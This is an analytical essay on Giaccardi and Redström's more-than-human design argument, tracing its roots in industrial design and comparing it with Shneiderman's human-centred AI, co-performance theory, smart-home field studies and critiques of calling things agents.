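# Elisa Giaccardi and Johan Redström on technology and more-than-human design

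## The 2020 paper and the design tradition it questions

More-than-human design is an approach in design research that treats non-human things, and often other species and ecosystems, as able to act and as affected by design. Researchers who apply it to technology often cite Elisa Giaccardi and Johan Redström's *Technology and More-Than-Human Design* (2020), a twelve-page essay in the journal *Design Issues*. Giaccardi and Redström argue that human-centred design, which means designing a product around the needs, intentions and experience of its users, may be reaching its limits. They attribute this to the spread of networked computational things, such as voice assistants, smart watches and recommendation systems, which run on data, change after release and interact with one another as well as with people. They propose that designers treat such things as participants in design instead of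 passive tools.

When the essay appeared, Giaccardi worked at Delft University of Technology and Redström was Professor of Design at Umeå Institute of Design in Sweden. Giaccardi is now Professor in More-than-human Design at the Politecnico di Milano, where she leads the Design Intelligences Institute. Redström moved to the University of Gothenburg in October 2025. Both had already worked on the subject before the essay. Redström's 2001 doctoral thesis was on the design of everyday computational things, at a time when computers were turning from machines for work into things people live with. In 2018, Giaccardi and the design researcher Lenneke Kuijer proposed that people and computational things carry out everyday practices together, which they called co-performance.

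In this conceptual essay, Giaccardi and Redström reason from examples, chiefly Facebook, the Apple Watch and the cash machine, and from earlier work in design and philosophy. They report no experiment, interviews or comparison between products made with different methods. A reader can accept their description of the examples and still dispute what they infer from it.

### How use became the measure of design

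Giaccardi and Redström trace present-day design back to the factory. The first makers of machine-made goods imitated the look of handwork, often badly and in substitute materials. The idea of uniting art and technology then took hold at places such as the Bauhaus, the German school of art and design that opened in 1919, and designers began to look for forms that suited machine production.

Mass production also made mistakes more serious. A carpenter who makes a poor chair can improve the next one, but a factory may make ten thousand faulty copies before anyone notices. Designers responded by making prototypes, trial versions that a team builds, tests and corrects until they are good enough to copy. Giaccardi and Redström see the prototype above all as a means of control. People lost control over how things were made when machines replaced handwork, and designers regained some of it by settling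 the product's form before production began.

A design team needs a standard for judging whether a product is right, and over time that standard became use. The 2020 essay covers this step only briefly, but Redström (2026) describes in *Arts of Living with Machines* how it happened in Sweden. In 1913 the educator Ellen Key argued that a lamp on a plain foot is more beautiful than an ornate one, partly because it is easier to clean and move, and that a slender-necked wine bottle is more beautiful than a squat one because it pours better. The architects and critics behind the Stockholm Exhibition of 1930, facing a housing crisis, wanted to shape everything according to its function. They also wrote of their worry that people were becoming slaves to the machines.

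Redström connects the worry with the new standard through a distinction that the American writer Lewis Mumford drew in 1934 between tools, which lend themselves to manipulation, and machines, which lend themselves to automatic action. People looking at a machine ask what it does, whereas people picking up a tool ask what they can do with it. Redström suggests that early designers may have recast machines and their products as tools so that people could feel in charge again, though he concedes that the designers may not have intended this. The Swedish texts do contain both the fear of machines and the praise of usefulness, but the link between the two is his own inference from one country's history.

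Later designers turned the concern with use into a working method. A team designing a kettle in this tradition would watch people make tea, build a rough model, find out where they scald their fingers and change the handle until they stop. Success means that the kettle does what its user wants, without fuss. Giaccardi, Redström and Nicenboim (2025), in *The making(s) of more-than-human design*, add that user-centred design often grew out of a need to defend people in dehumanising industrial settings. (Iohanna Nicenboim is an interaction designer at Delft.)

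Giaccardi and Redström use "human-centred" in a somewhat wider sense than a practitioner might. They mean that designers, whatever their motives, shape products to appear to each user as useful things, ready for a purpose. This definition can include the many projects that are not governed by real people's needs. A company that never talks to its customers can still practise human-centred design in this sense, and better user research would not by itself answer the criticism.

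### Products that go on changing

The case for change begins with ordinary software. A travel app may combine one company's maps, another's payment system and a third's reviews only when someone opens it, so no complete product exists beforehand. Engineers call this runtime assembly. The developers also keep changing their own part in small steps, sometimes releasing a new version every day. Giaccardi and Redström see this as "a complete intertwining of development and deployment".

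Giaccardi and Redström expect products that learn in use to take the process further. A music service adjusts its recommendations to what listeners play and skip, so its choices in March may differ from those in January without anyone having decided on that particular change. In industrial design, a product was designed first and used afterwards. They call these periods design time and use time, and the two merge when products are continuously updated and keep learning. A prototype can still help a team find out what to make, but it no longer determines what people will be using a year later. They therefore expect the designer's work to become more like looking after something than like perfecting a model for the factory.

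Products that learn challenge the older design tradition more than daily releases do. People still decide on each release, and a company can test it on users as it would a prototype, only more often. A product that learns can change its behaviour in response to the data it takes in without anyone deciding on the change. In 2020 Giaccardi and Redström wrote about this partly in the future tense, saying that the assistants, fitness trackers and booking algorithms "of our future" would begin to evolve through their encounters with the world. By 2026 Redström was writing in the present tense about AI taking over roles that people used to fill, and at an alarming pace.

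Familiar shapes make the change hard to notice. People wear an Apple Watch as they would a mechanical one, but it is part of a system that includes preventive health care and may extend to insurance. An insurer might see the watch as a source of data about the wearer's habits, a relation that watchmakers of the past didn't have to design for.

Giaccardi and Redström wrote the essay with the technology scandals of 2017 and 2018 in mind, among them Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, Uber's surge pricing and Amazon's algorithmic management of warehouse workers. Designers had responded with manifestos for more honest products, and companies with lists of principles for AI. The European Union had already adopted its data protection regulation in 2016. Giaccardi and Redström accept that society needs regulation and control mechanisms, but object that such measures leave the practice of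 design itself unchanged.

### What the authors do not claim

Giaccardi and Redström want to revisit human-centred design because people are no longer alone in acting, designing and changing things, "not because humans matter less". They reject the idea that their argument gives machines a claim to moral consideration or people less of one. They later add that a more-than-human orientation does not stop designers from caring for people.

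"Participation" already had a settled meaning in design. In participatory design, a tradition with roots in Scandinavian workplace democracy, the people whom a new system will affect help to design it because they have a right to a say. Giaccardi and Redström's notion of participation, by contrast, "has nothing to do with technology acquiring rights". They base it on the observation that if a thing learns, acts and changes, a designer who treats it as a passive tool will overlook much of what it does. They admit that the idea of technological participants is "deeply unsettling" and leave open what futures it may lead to.

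Many designers argue that because people live together with other species, they have responsibilities beyond their own needs and wishes. In note 11, Giaccardi and Redström call this another central reason for moving design past its human-centred view, but say that their own topic is a different one. They still ask several times for design "in the interest of people and the environment", and in their last sentence they list "forms of life" beside algorithms among the partners that designers should take on.

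### Decentring the human

Later writers often call this outlook "decentring the human", meaning that designers stop treating the human user as the only actor or reference point, without denying that people matter. In the 2020 essay, Giaccardi and Redström use the word "decentering" only in note 15, a list of related work, where it describes research on cities. The list includes a paper on robot citizenship that Giaccardi co-wrote and a 2016 article by the design scholar Laura Forlano whose title contains the word.

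Giaccardi came closer to the idea in a book chapter of the same year, *Casting Things as Partners in Design* (2020), which, unlike the essay, contains case studies. In one, her team fitted six motor scooters in Taipei with time-lapse cameras, which took a picture every ten seconds, and phones that logged location. After three days of recording, six professional actors studied the material, and each played one of the scooters in an interview with a designer. Giaccardi writes that the actors showed great potential to "decenter human perspective". One of them, speaking as a scooter, sorted the world into things that stay still, things that move by themselves and things that other things move. The designers also noticed that a scooter's function depends on its speed. People use it as a shopping cart at walking pace through a street market, and as a bench for chatting with friends in a parking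 lot. This finding is useful for designing scooters, but it came from cameras, location data and the imagination of trained actors, and it gives no access to a scooter's own point of view, if a scooter can have one.

By 2023 the word had spread widely enough to need sorting out. Nicenboim, Oogjes and colleagues (2023), in *Decentering Through Design*, searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing, and found 245 papers that used some form of it. They grouped the papers by what each writer wanted to move out of the centre:

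- human privilege over other species
- the designer's own perspective
- human intention as the only source of action
- human knowledge as the only kind that counts
- the power of dominant social groups

Some of the work on dominant groups belongs to participatory design and advocacy and has no stated tie to more-than-human design, so 245 does not measure the size of the movement. Nicenboim and colleagues also say that newcomers often misunderstand decentring as a plan to exclude people from design altogether. But they do not treat every worry about the term as a mistake. Questions in their own discussions included whether decentring means caring less for our species and whether it can be dangerous.

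### From technology to ecology

The matter that Giaccardi and Redström put aside in note 11 soon became central. In *More-than-human Design in Practice* (2024), the editors of a conference track, Nicenboim, Lindley and colleagues, including Giaccardi, credited the 2020 essay with first suggesting that designers work "with" technologies and not only for them. The papers they gathered under that idea covered driving assistants and thermostats, but also gulls in the port of Rotterdam, microbes, and the relations between embroiderers in Mexico and plants.

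Giaccardi and Redström widened their argument in the 2025 text with Nicenboim, which introduces a special issue of the journal *Human-Computer Interaction*. It opens with the effects of human activity on the planet. They now cite climate change and the depletion of resources, as well as opaque machines, as reasons to doubt human-centred design. Three of the ten articles in the issue are about plants or microbes: tomatoes, mosses and the bacteria of the human gut. Others cover the terms of service of connected devices, conflicts over energy in smart homes, and responsibility shared between people and machines.

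Giaccardi and colleagues unify this range by drawing on the feminist philosopher Rosi Braidotti, who sees posthumanism as combining two critiques. The first is of anthropocentrism, the habit of placing human beings above everything else. The second is of who counts as human in European humanism, which, on this view, took as its norm a person who was male, white and able-bodied. Applied to design, this second critique, which the 2020 essay doesn't make, means that "the user" was never everyone, and that designers who served this figure put some people's wants before those of other people and before other forms of life.

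Giaccardi and Redström are also more generous to user-centred design than they had been before. They write that the good it did in mass production and technology "cannot be overstated", and that it has been highly effective at giving people products that meet their requirements. But they object that it favours short-term needs and habits of consumption, and gives designers few ways to consider future generations or ecosystems.

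They are less firm about rights than in 2020. Then, they held that participation had nothing to do with rights; now they write that it "may be less about" granting moral rights to species or AI. In describing some of the articles in the issue, they also call the species and things around us "entities with a form of agency that demands ethical consideration". Someone who accepted the 2020 essay because it didn't require granting machines moral standing would have reason to hesitate here.

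The three authors do not say whether all this amounts to a change of paradigm, a replacement of the field's basic assumptions. They think that question is "better saved for later", and they allow that some of this may restate familiar matters in new terms. The field is unsettled. In *More-than-Human Perspectives in Human-Computer Interaction Research*, Eriksson, Yoo and colleagues (2024) observe that researchers do not yet share an understanding of what "more-than-human" involves, and they review forty papers to map the motives, approaches and practices in use. The nineteen organisers of a 2025 workshop, *The Future of More-Than-Human Design* (Barendregt, Bekker and colleagues, 2025), included Giaccardi and Redström. They wrote that much of the work was still theoretical or speculative and far from changing industry.

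The wider programme creates a problem for the argument about technology because it combines two reasons for attending to nonhumans, and someone can accept either one and reject the other. According to the 2020 paper, designers should attend to a recommendation system because it does things that they will otherwise miss. They should attend to a lagoon or a forest because their products can damage it, and that reason would hold even if machines had never learned anything.

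## Why human-centred design is said to fail

The claim that designers miss much of what a recommendation system does rests on what Giaccardi and Redström call the paradox of human-centred design. When algorithms disrupt people's lives, a common response is to ask designers to place the human even more firmly at the centre. Giaccardi and Redström think this may add to the problem. Designers serve users by making a product feel simple, and they make it feel simple by hiding what it does. The essay puts much of this in the form of questions, but as an argument it runs as follows:

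1. Human-centred design presents a thing as a tool for one user's purpose.
2. Networked computational things learn, change, deal with other things and serve several parties at once.
3. To keep such things looking like tools, designers hide much of what they do behind a seamless experience.
4. Designers cannot care for people affected by actions that their own methods hide.

Giaccardi and Redström conclude that human-centred design cannot give proper form to these technologies, and that designers should treat things as participants.

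### A tool standing by

As evidence that designers think of one person with one tool, Giaccardi and Redström cite the terms "personal computer" and "user interface". They also note that online services track which individual is using them at a given moment, and that even social media reach each person through an app on that person's own device.

Giaccardi and Redström explain this habit with two ideas from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. The first is the hammer in *Being and Time* (1927), which they use to illustrate the ideal tool, one that does nothing on its own and extends the arm of whoever picks it up. The second is the "standing reserve", from his 1953 lecture *The Question Concerning Technology*, where he argued that modern technology makes everything appear as stock available on demand. In his examples, a power station turns the Rhine into a supplier of water power, and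 an airliner on the runway counts only as transport ready to leave. Giaccardi and Redström take from this the idea of technology "standing by" until someone needs it.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger* explains, a tool in *Being and Time* always belongs to a network of other tools. Writing with a pen, for example, involves paper, a desk and a chair. So the hammer is a poor example of one user and one device in isolation. The standing reserve also includes nature and, up to a point, people. Heidegger mentions the phrase "human resources", but he holds that people never become mere reserve, because they take part in the ordering. He also denies that this ordering is simply something people do, which makes it doubtful that a new design method could end it.

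The argument about design does not depend on any of this, and later researchers often leave it out. Tran, Parker and colleagues (2025), for example, describe the standing reserve in *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* as a resource optimised for one-to-one service to humans. Heidegger's wider idea may suit the essay's examples better than the hammer does, since an advertising business treats its users' attention as stock to be used on demand.

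### One thing for several parties

Redström and the design researcher Heather Wiltse coined the term "fluid assemblage" for digital things that are made of many connected parts and keep changing. Wiltse (2020), in *Revealing Relations of Fluid Assemblages*, uses Spotify as an example. A listener sees a music player, but behind it Wiltse found artist information from another company, advertising tools from Google, and a selection of music that varied with the listener's account, location and time of day. Because each listener gets a different arrangement, listeners cannot easily pool what they notice, whereas two owners of the same hammer could.

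Wiltse also describes what she calls reverse intentionality, in which one person's use of a thing becomes something another party can observe. Her bank once wrote to say that she had not been opening its emails. She had been receiving them, but her mail program did not load the embedded content that would have sent a signal back. Most senders who track emails never complain, so a recipient seldom learns that someone is watching or has drawn a false conclusion.

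The smart watch in the 2020 essay has the same dual role, because its data may serve an insurer as well as the wearer. Suppose, though the essay reports no such case, that an insurer raised a wearer's premium because the data showed that she slept badly. A design team testing the watch with her would have asked whether she could read her pulse while running and whether the strap chafed. The watch could have passed on both counts and her premium would still have risen, because the test did not cover the insurer's use of the data.

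Giaccardi and Redström describe Facebook as a place for friends to share events and experiences, a marketing platform for advertisers, and a tool for others to gather data about people. Wiltse compared the site's opening page for users with the one for businesses and found no apparent link between the two. Giaccardi and Redström argue that much of what troubles people about Facebook arises where these uses meet. They cite Cambridge Analytica's use of data from the site as an example of how differently two parties can use the same thing.

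They ask designers to attend to three kinds of making on Facebook:

- **"People who make things"** are users who turn parts of their lives into posts and events.
- **"Things that make other things"** are those posts and events once they draw attention to further ones, such as advertisements.
- **"Things that make people"** are the algorithms that select what appears and, as the essay puts it, "take over identity".

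For instance, a man might post pictures of a skiing holiday. The software shows him advertisements for ski passes and shows his friends the skiing pictures more often than his other posts. After a winter of this, his friends think of him as a skier, and perhaps he does too. Giaccardi and Redström want designers to give people new "handles" for understanding and adjusting each part of this process, but they do not describe any. Their claim about identity is the weakest of the three. A selection of posts can influence how others see someone, but Giaccardi and Redström offer no evidence that it takes over the person's identity.

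### Who does the hiding, and why

Some design theorists openly recommend hiding how a product works. Wiltse quotes Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote in 2006 that users need not understand a technology correctly, only well enough to use it smoothly. She also quotes an Apple advertisement for a phone "so immersive the device itself disappears into the experience". Heidegger had observed that a skilled user stops noticing a tool until it breaks. Wiltse points out that breakdown does not expose digital things in the same way, because a dead phone reveals nothing about the services behind it. A partial failure may reveal more. When Facebook loaded slowly, she sometimes saw descriptions such as "1 person, sitting, child" where a photograph was about to appear, and so learned that the site had labelled the picture's contents. She supposes that the labels were meant to help people with impaired sight.

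Giaccardi and Redström say it may or may not matter ethically that people cannot see what a machine is doing. They worry that, as automation advances, designers find it harder to decide which actions they may hide and which need a person's attention.

It is less clear that human-centred design is to blame. In Umeå University's interview *Changing Things*, Wiltse says that free services funded by advertising are "clearly not user-centered design" in the sense of caring about people's experience, values and integrity. She blames the business model. These companies earn money from data, so they have a reason to keep people logged in and to hide what happens while they are. She says the trouble with Facebook is that its makers put advertisers' needs ahead of users'. Giaccardi and Redström can reply that their broad definition of human-centred design covers such products too, and that the design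 tradition does provide the ways of hiding what happens. But the companies' reason for hiding it is how they earn money, and a new design method would not change that.

Human-centred design arguably considers more than one user. Service designers plan for staff, customers and suppliers together, and participatory designers bring in groups whose interests conflict. Giaccardi and Redström answer that service designers still organise their work around a single user's series of contacts with the service. Participatory design may involve many people, they argue, but it still assumes that "only humans make things". On this assumption, they write, all that remains is to study people further and revise the design until it is right.

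The reply about participatory design changes the objection. The original objection was that designers consider too few people, which a workshop that included the watch's wearer, the insurer and a data-protection officer would largely address. The new objection is that designers fail to treat the software as a maker, and it is convincing only if the software contributes something that no person in the workshop could represent.

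The older charge still has supporters. In *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies*, Zhu, Sanches and colleagues (2025) examined a menstruation tracker, a fitness app and the Oura ring, which classifies its wearer's state of well-being. They argue that human-centred work on machine learning still concentrates on a "siloed interaction" between user and system and leaves out the wider relations around it. As evidence, they cite the field's preoccupation with usability and users' mental models. Their support is not wholly independent, since they start from posthumanist theory and draw on the 2020 essay.

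### Shneiderman's alternative

The most direct rival to the essay's conclusion appeared in the same year. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) argues that more automation need not mean less human control. Engineers had long used a ten-step scale, published in 1978, that runs from a person doing everything to a computer that "acts autonomously, ignoring the human". Shneiderman replaces this scale with separate measures of automation and human control, and argues that good design can often achieve high levels of both. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of the field, still presents this idea as his key insight.

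Shneiderman illustrates this with devices that give pain relief after surgery. A simple drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A machine that chose every dose from sensor readings would add automation but leave the patient out, and sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels. A trigger that patients squeeze gives them control, provided a lock prevents another dose for six to ten minutes. His preferred design keeps the trigger, uses machine learning to set safe doses and explains to patients why there is a limit. A hospital control centre monitors hundreds of the devices and reviews their records.

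Shneiderman regards hidden automation as a failure of human-centred design. He cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic flight-control system depended on a single sensor. The designers believed the system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and pilots received no training to override it. His design rules require continuous display of what matters, feedback on every action and steps the user can reverse. If he is right, designers don't have to hide a machine's workings to make it useful, and the third step of the argument describes bad practice that human-centred designers already have reason to correct. He also rejects the essay's remedy in advance: "Computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners".

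Shneiderman's answer works best where everyone wants roughly the same result. Patients and hospitals both want pain relief without an overdose, and pilots and airlines both want the aircraft to land. Facebook's users and advertisers do not share an aim in this way. A user could have excellent control over her own feed and still not know what an advertiser has learned from it, because his feedback rules concern the user's own intentions. He says only one thing about recommendation systems, that better user control could raise satisfaction and limit malicious use. Otherwise he relies on institutions outside the product, such as regulators, auditors and certifying bodies. He includes insurance companies because they compensate people for failures, but in the smart-watch example the insurer is one of the parties whose use of the data needs watching.

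Luo, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) try to combine both views in a workshop proposal, *Co-Constructing Agency in Human-AI Interactions*. They read Shneiderman's two measures as allowing high human agency together with high AI agency, and add the posthumanist idea that people and AI produce agency jointly. But Shneiderman wrote of automation rather than agency. He chose a word that applies even to a dishwasher, and he did so while denying that computers are partners.

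### Trust marks and lists of principles

Giaccardi and Redström also reject preserving the present framework by adding ethical safeguards. Their example is the Trustable Technology Mark, a label meant to help buyers of connected devices choose well and to let companies prove that their products deserve trust. They call such efforts laudable, "but locked into old design ideals and ultimately impractical". The old ideal is honesty, which means that an object should look like what it is and make plain what it can do. A label suits a kettle, which stays as it was when tested, but a smart speaker might start exchanging data with a new service a month after earning one.

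Giaccardi and Redström make a similar objection to principles and toolkits that tell designers which properties to aim for, such as the fairest model or the most explainable algorithm. These are properties of one component, but the harm may come from how several things interact. A watch's explanation of why it recommends an early night could be perfectly clear and still not mention the insurer. They therefore want designers to move from "know-what" to "know-how", meaning the skill of shaping and looking after relations that keep changing. They also call for new legal frameworks and revised professional codes, but they don't want designers to wait for them.

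This is a good objection to a one-time certificate, but it is much weaker against oversight that continues through a product's life, such as the repeated reviews of data quality and public reports of failures that Shneiderman recommends. Giaccardi and Redström also don't support the word "impractical" with any account of how the mark fared.

### From visible actions to participants

Even if designers should bring these hidden actions into view, they could do so with logs, audits and maps of where the data goes, and still regard the software as a complicated product that people made and must answer for. Engineers monitor a power grid in this way without treating its transformers as participants. Giaccardi and Redström therefore need a further premise, that designers who treat a thing as a participant will understand or shape its actions better than designers who inspect it as a product.

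Giaccardi comes closest to defending this premise in her chapter on things as partners. She sets aside whether things have intentions and treats the matter as one of method. She argues that things with sensors and software may register what people cannot perceive, or what designers have not thought relevant. She also wants the partnership to do more than serve people's existing purposes, so that what a thing records can change how designers understand the problem.

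That is plausible, and someone could test it by giving two design teams the same recordings and asking only one of them to treat the thing as a partner. The Taipei scooter project doesn't settle this, because its cameras and location logs might have led the designers to the same findings without the actors.

Giaccardi and Redström could also defend the last step without claiming that it leads to better designs. They might say that if a playlist generator already makes part of the product after release, it is a participant whether or not designers treat it as one. But the conclusion would then depend on what it means for software to make something or to act.

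## What it means to say that things act

"Act" can mean at least four things, and a home thermostat helps to tell them apart:

- making a difference: a thermostat set too high raises the gas bill, but so does a door that someone leaves open
- performing part of a practice, meaning a shared routine such as cooking, doing laundry or heating a house: a thermostat turns on the heating, a job that residents once did by hand
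- acting on intentions: a resident turns up the heating because her mother is coming to dinner and feels the cold
- bearing moral responsibility: a landlord who leaves tenants without heat in January has wronged them, and the boiler has not

Giaccardi and Redström's argument requires things to make a difference and to perform parts of practices, but not to have intentions or bear responsibility. When they explain why things are participants, they put "learn", "act" and "change" in quotation marks. Giaccardi (2020) is more explicit in *Casting Things as Partners in Design*: "The question is methodological."

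Her own cases give the method mixed support. In one, four hobbyists put sensors on objects at home, hoping to find ideas for things to build. They had trouble relating the graphs to their lives, and most of their ideas were for automation, such as curtains that open at sunrise. One hobbyist took a steady temperature reading at a shoe cabinet as a sign that people were in the room, and could then see no other meaning in it. When the hobbyists swapped data, somebody else thought the cabinet would make a good terrarium for farming reptiles for leather. The new idea came from giving the data to another person, which designers can do without regarding a sensor as a partner.

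The best-known source for the idea that things act is the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who counted anything that makes a difference as an actor, even a hammer or a door closer (Timaite and Castelle, *Agents Without Agency*, 2025). Giaccardi and Redström do not cite him in the 2020 essay. Giaccardi does in her chapter, but she relies more on the feminist theorist Karen Barad, for whom agency emerges from the way the world keeps rearranging itself and is not something that people or artefacts have. Giaccardi also quotes the anthropologist Tim Ingold: "It is not, then, that things have agency". The 2020 essay is less careful, and predicts that products that learn "will begin to express agency".

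Making a difference is too weak a notion of acting for Giaccardi and Redström's essay. A hammer makes a difference, and they think something has changed since the hammer. They need the idea of a thing performing part of a practice to explain what has changed.

Some of their wording suggests more than either. They ask designers to account for the "worldview" of things and to understand what things "do and want to do", and Giaccardi's chapter mentions the "always-withdrawing inner life of things". They immediately define a worldview as the values, principles and logics that determine what a thing does with its data. The talk of wanting follows a passage on cash machines, where what a component "wants" is little more than what it requires of another component. A music service's "values" might amount to a rule for keeping people listening. The word "worldview" makes it easier to forget that someone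 at the company chose that rule.

Designers can also use the language of intentions without believing that things have intentions. *Would the Trees Dim the Lights?* (2023) proposes that participatory designers adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" towards nonhumans, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Giaccardi and Redström could read their own phrases this way, but they don't say that they do.

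### Co-performance

*Co-performance* (Kuijer and Giaccardi, 2018) works out what it means for a thing to perform part of a practice. It starts from practice theory, a group of social theories about shared routines. A practice such as cooking guides each cook, but it also consists of all the occasions on which people cook, so heating meals in a microwave became an acceptable way to cook after millions of people had done it. Kuijer and Giaccardi borrow the philosopher Theodore Schatzki's distinction between two kinds of agency. One is making something happen, or helping to. The other is doing something that, in the situation, counts as carrying on a practice.

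Practice theorists had generally treated people as the only performers and things as their resources, which gave a chair, a door and a thermostat the same status. Kuijer and Giaccardi distinguish the thermostat from the chair because it has sensors and a program, and can run the heating when nobody is at home. They call it a co-performer, with capabilities that differ from a person's.

They waver over how far to take this. In their introduction they want designers to acknowledge computational artefacts as performers "in their own right", but a few pages later they write that artefacts cannot be, because practices include emotions and motives. The later passage fits the rest of the paper better. Cooking matters because people need food and enjoy it, and a machine that stirs the pot has a role only because of that. A thermostat can embody somebody's idea of a proper temperature, but it cannot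 settle whether that temperature is right for the people in the room. They write that what counts as appropriate performance is in the end "a human judgment", so co-performance gives machines no authority over how people should live.

### From coal fires to smart thermostats

Kuijer and Giaccardi illustrate the idea with home heating in the United Kingdom from the 1920s onwards. They draw on a historical study of social housing, which Kuijer co-wrote, and on published designs for smart thermostats.

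People added coal to a fire in batches, and the fire went out by itself. Gas keeps flowing once someone opens the valve, so it can feed a fire all night, and people had to learn to turn the heating off. Over the following decades they came to expect a warm house while they slept and when they came home. British design guidelines from 1961 still assumed that the heating in social housing would be off at night. By the time Kuijer and Giaccardi wrote, a European eco-labelling directive for thermostats accepted indoor temperatures that never fell below 16°C.

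The guidelines are good evidence that standards rose, but they don't show how. Kuijer and Giaccardi think it likely that some people left early gas fires burning overnight, by accident or as an experiment, and that heating an empty or sleeping house came to seem normal because it was already happening. They say no systematic research has tracked this, and they call their account "somewhat speculative". They also accept that gas was not the only cause.

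Programmable thermostats then took over the decision about when to heat. Residents who feel cold can put on a jumper or shut the window, and they know whether guests are coming. A programmed thermostat works from a timetable and the room temperature, so if someone leaves a door open, the heating burns more gas. Designers of smart thermostats have tried to make up for this with more data, including phone locations, movement around the house and even sweat. Kuijer and Giaccardi reply that the device must still rely on its designers' assumptions about what people want. Professionals who have never seen the house now make a decision that residents used to make in the room, on the day.

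This gives designers power over residents. Kuijer and Giaccardi describe a wristband that signalled to a Nest thermostat when its wearer had fallen asleep, so that the bedroom could cool to a supposedly ideal 18.3 to 22.2°C. According to a review they cite, the system allowed no sleep setting below 15.5°C. Residents can't discuss that minimum with the designer who set it years earlier, as they could discuss the heating with a partner. The idea of a healthy sleeping temperature comes from national health advice and sleep research, and other researchers dispute it.

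Kuijer and Giaccardi would consider letting residents decide again when to heat the house, because that depends on who is at home, what they are doing and how they feel. They do not want residents to control every detail. Most people happily leave it to experts to work out how much gas will warm a room by one degree.

The history of heating supports their worry about designers better than it supports their new category. The largest change came from pipes and valves, which neither sense nor learn, and anyone who accepts that ordinary equipment makes a difference could explain that change. Co-performance becomes useful only later, once a device starts to control when the heating comes on.

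### Eleven smart homes

*Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations* (2026) extends the concept to workplaces. *The everyday enactment of interfaces*, by van Beek, Giaccardi and colleagues (2023), applies it to homes. In March and April 2022, Evert van Beek visited eleven Dutch households, nine of which rented their homes. All had heat pumps and some form of home automation. Each visit lasted about an hour and a half and combined an interview with a filmed tour, during which residents re-enacted their routines.

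The researchers looked for moments when a routine had broken down, and traced them to three kinds of conflict. In the first, a system did what made sense in general but not at that moment. In one bedroom, fans came on at night to correct the temperature and woke the couple, who had to press buttons to stop them. The couple's family of six also had a boiler that heated only one batch of water a day, and the youngest child once had a cold shower. In the second, the residents' measure of success differed from the system's. One woman's wall display rated everything "good", but she could feel a draught and wanted less ventilation. In the third, sensors picked up the wrong things, as when a neighbour's cat set off the hallway lights and woke the people in the house.

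Residents did the job by hand, changed their surroundings or reprogrammed the system. A father and son found a web page meant for engineers and used it to quieten the ventilation. When such a fix became routine, van Beek and colleagues called it an enacted interface, a working arrangement between people and technology that no designer had planned. In one house, the scullery light did not come on in daylight, although the cupboards were dark. The residents put up a blind, which they pull down so that the sensor registers darkness and turns on the light.

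Van Beek and colleagues conclude that designers cannot predict what will suit a household and should stop trying to remove every conflict. Instead, designers should make systems that residents can adjust and that respond to those adjustments. For example, the heating might turn off when someone opens a window. At present, residents who open windows in heated rooms for fresh air waste some of the energy that the technology is meant to save.

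These visits are good evidence against the promise of a house that people can set and forget, but weaker evidence of a partnership, because the residents did nearly all the adapting. Van Beek and colleagues say that, for now, only people can improvise like this. A user-centred designer could read the same findings as a list of faults and start by fitting a larger boiler. The researchers did not compare these homes with more adjustable ones. They also acknowledge that they relied on people's memories of the breakdowns, learned about the machines mainly from the residents, and spoke mostly to tenants, who could not replace the equipment.

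### From functionality to responsiveness

In the 2020 essay, Giaccardi and Redström turn co-performance into an ethical aim. They want designers to think less about functionality (what a thing does for its user) and more about responsiveness (how people and things respond to one another).

The ethical part comes from Barad, who turns "responsibility" into "response-ability". On this view, being responsible is less about finding the right answer than about "inviting, welcoming, and enabling the response of the Other". Giaccardi and Redström add that things also connect and respond, and so are "response-able" too. The pun can mislead, because being able to respond does not make a smoke alarm answerable for a fire it fails to detect.

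Ingold distinguishes two ways of thinking about connections. Parts in an assembly add up, which he expresses as "and … and … and". In counterpoint, each melody develops in response to the others as they go along, which he expresses as "with … with … with". A designer thinking in terms of "and" might check that a thermostat, a window sensor and a boiler are all connected. Thinking in terms of "with", the same designer would ask what the heating does when someone opens the window, and what that person does next.

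Giaccardi and Redström also rely on the psychologist James Gibson, who used "affordance" for what something makes it possible to do. Gibson held that an affordance belongs to a relation rather than an object, so a low wall affords sitting to an adult but not to a toddler. To apply this to machines, they turn to Majid Iqbal, a writer on service design, who describes things by what they "need to be" and "need to have". When someone withdraws money, a cash machine checks the bank balance, converts part of it into notes and dispenses them. The balance "needs to be(come)" notes, so the account "needs to have" enough money.

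The cash machine is a clear example of how things depend on one another, but it fits poorly with Barad's ideas, because a customer whose account is empty is refused and not invited to respond.

The theory leads to three properties that Giaccardi and Redström want networked things to have:

- openness, so that a thing can become something else, as when a navigation app offers a different route to a familiar place
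- variety, so that it can be worth more in different settings, as with sensors that people use for different jobs around the home
- configurability, so that it can become several things by connecting to others, as when a fitness tracker also serves preventive health care

One example in Giaccardi's chapter is Connected Resources, a set of small sensors and other devices that older people can combine as they like. In one scenario, a woman with mild hearing loss is waiting for a delivery, and one device lights up when another detects a sound elsewhere in the house. The idea came from a project with people aged 65 to 78. Researchers attached sensors to their household objects, collected two months of data from three homes and used machine learning to look for patterns. Nearly a year later, they discussed the patterns with the residents. In one case, nobody had opened the fridge around dinner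 time, and the researchers learned that one person ate at her daughter's. But the interviews also produced examples that were not in the data, and Giaccardi concedes that simply talking about the subject will bring out more.

Giaccardi and Redström also want designers to make the decisions that pass from everyday life to developers "explicit and contestable". This addresses the thermostat problem most directly, since a resident could then find out that someone had set a minimum of 15.5°C and challenge it. Configurability may make such challenges harder, because a wearer who learns only afterwards that her watch has connected to an insurer has little left to contest.

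### Objections to calling things agents

Some critics of this language are sympathetic to the wider project. The design researcher Jelle van Dijk (2020), in *Post-human interaction design, yes, but cautiously*, welcomes attempts to look beyond human interests but rejects the idea that objects have lives of their own. He imagines a household robot with a neural network that outputs 1 when its camera shows a person and 2 when it shows a cat. He argues that engineers chose the categories and a sensor that records only some things, so people are wrong to say that the network learned the difference by itself. In his view, people think with smart objects, but the objects themselves do not think.

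Van Dijk believes the mistake can do harm. A family that regards its Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, as a member of the household may not notice that it can gather data for a company. He compares the Roomba to a spy camera disguised as a ballpoint pen.

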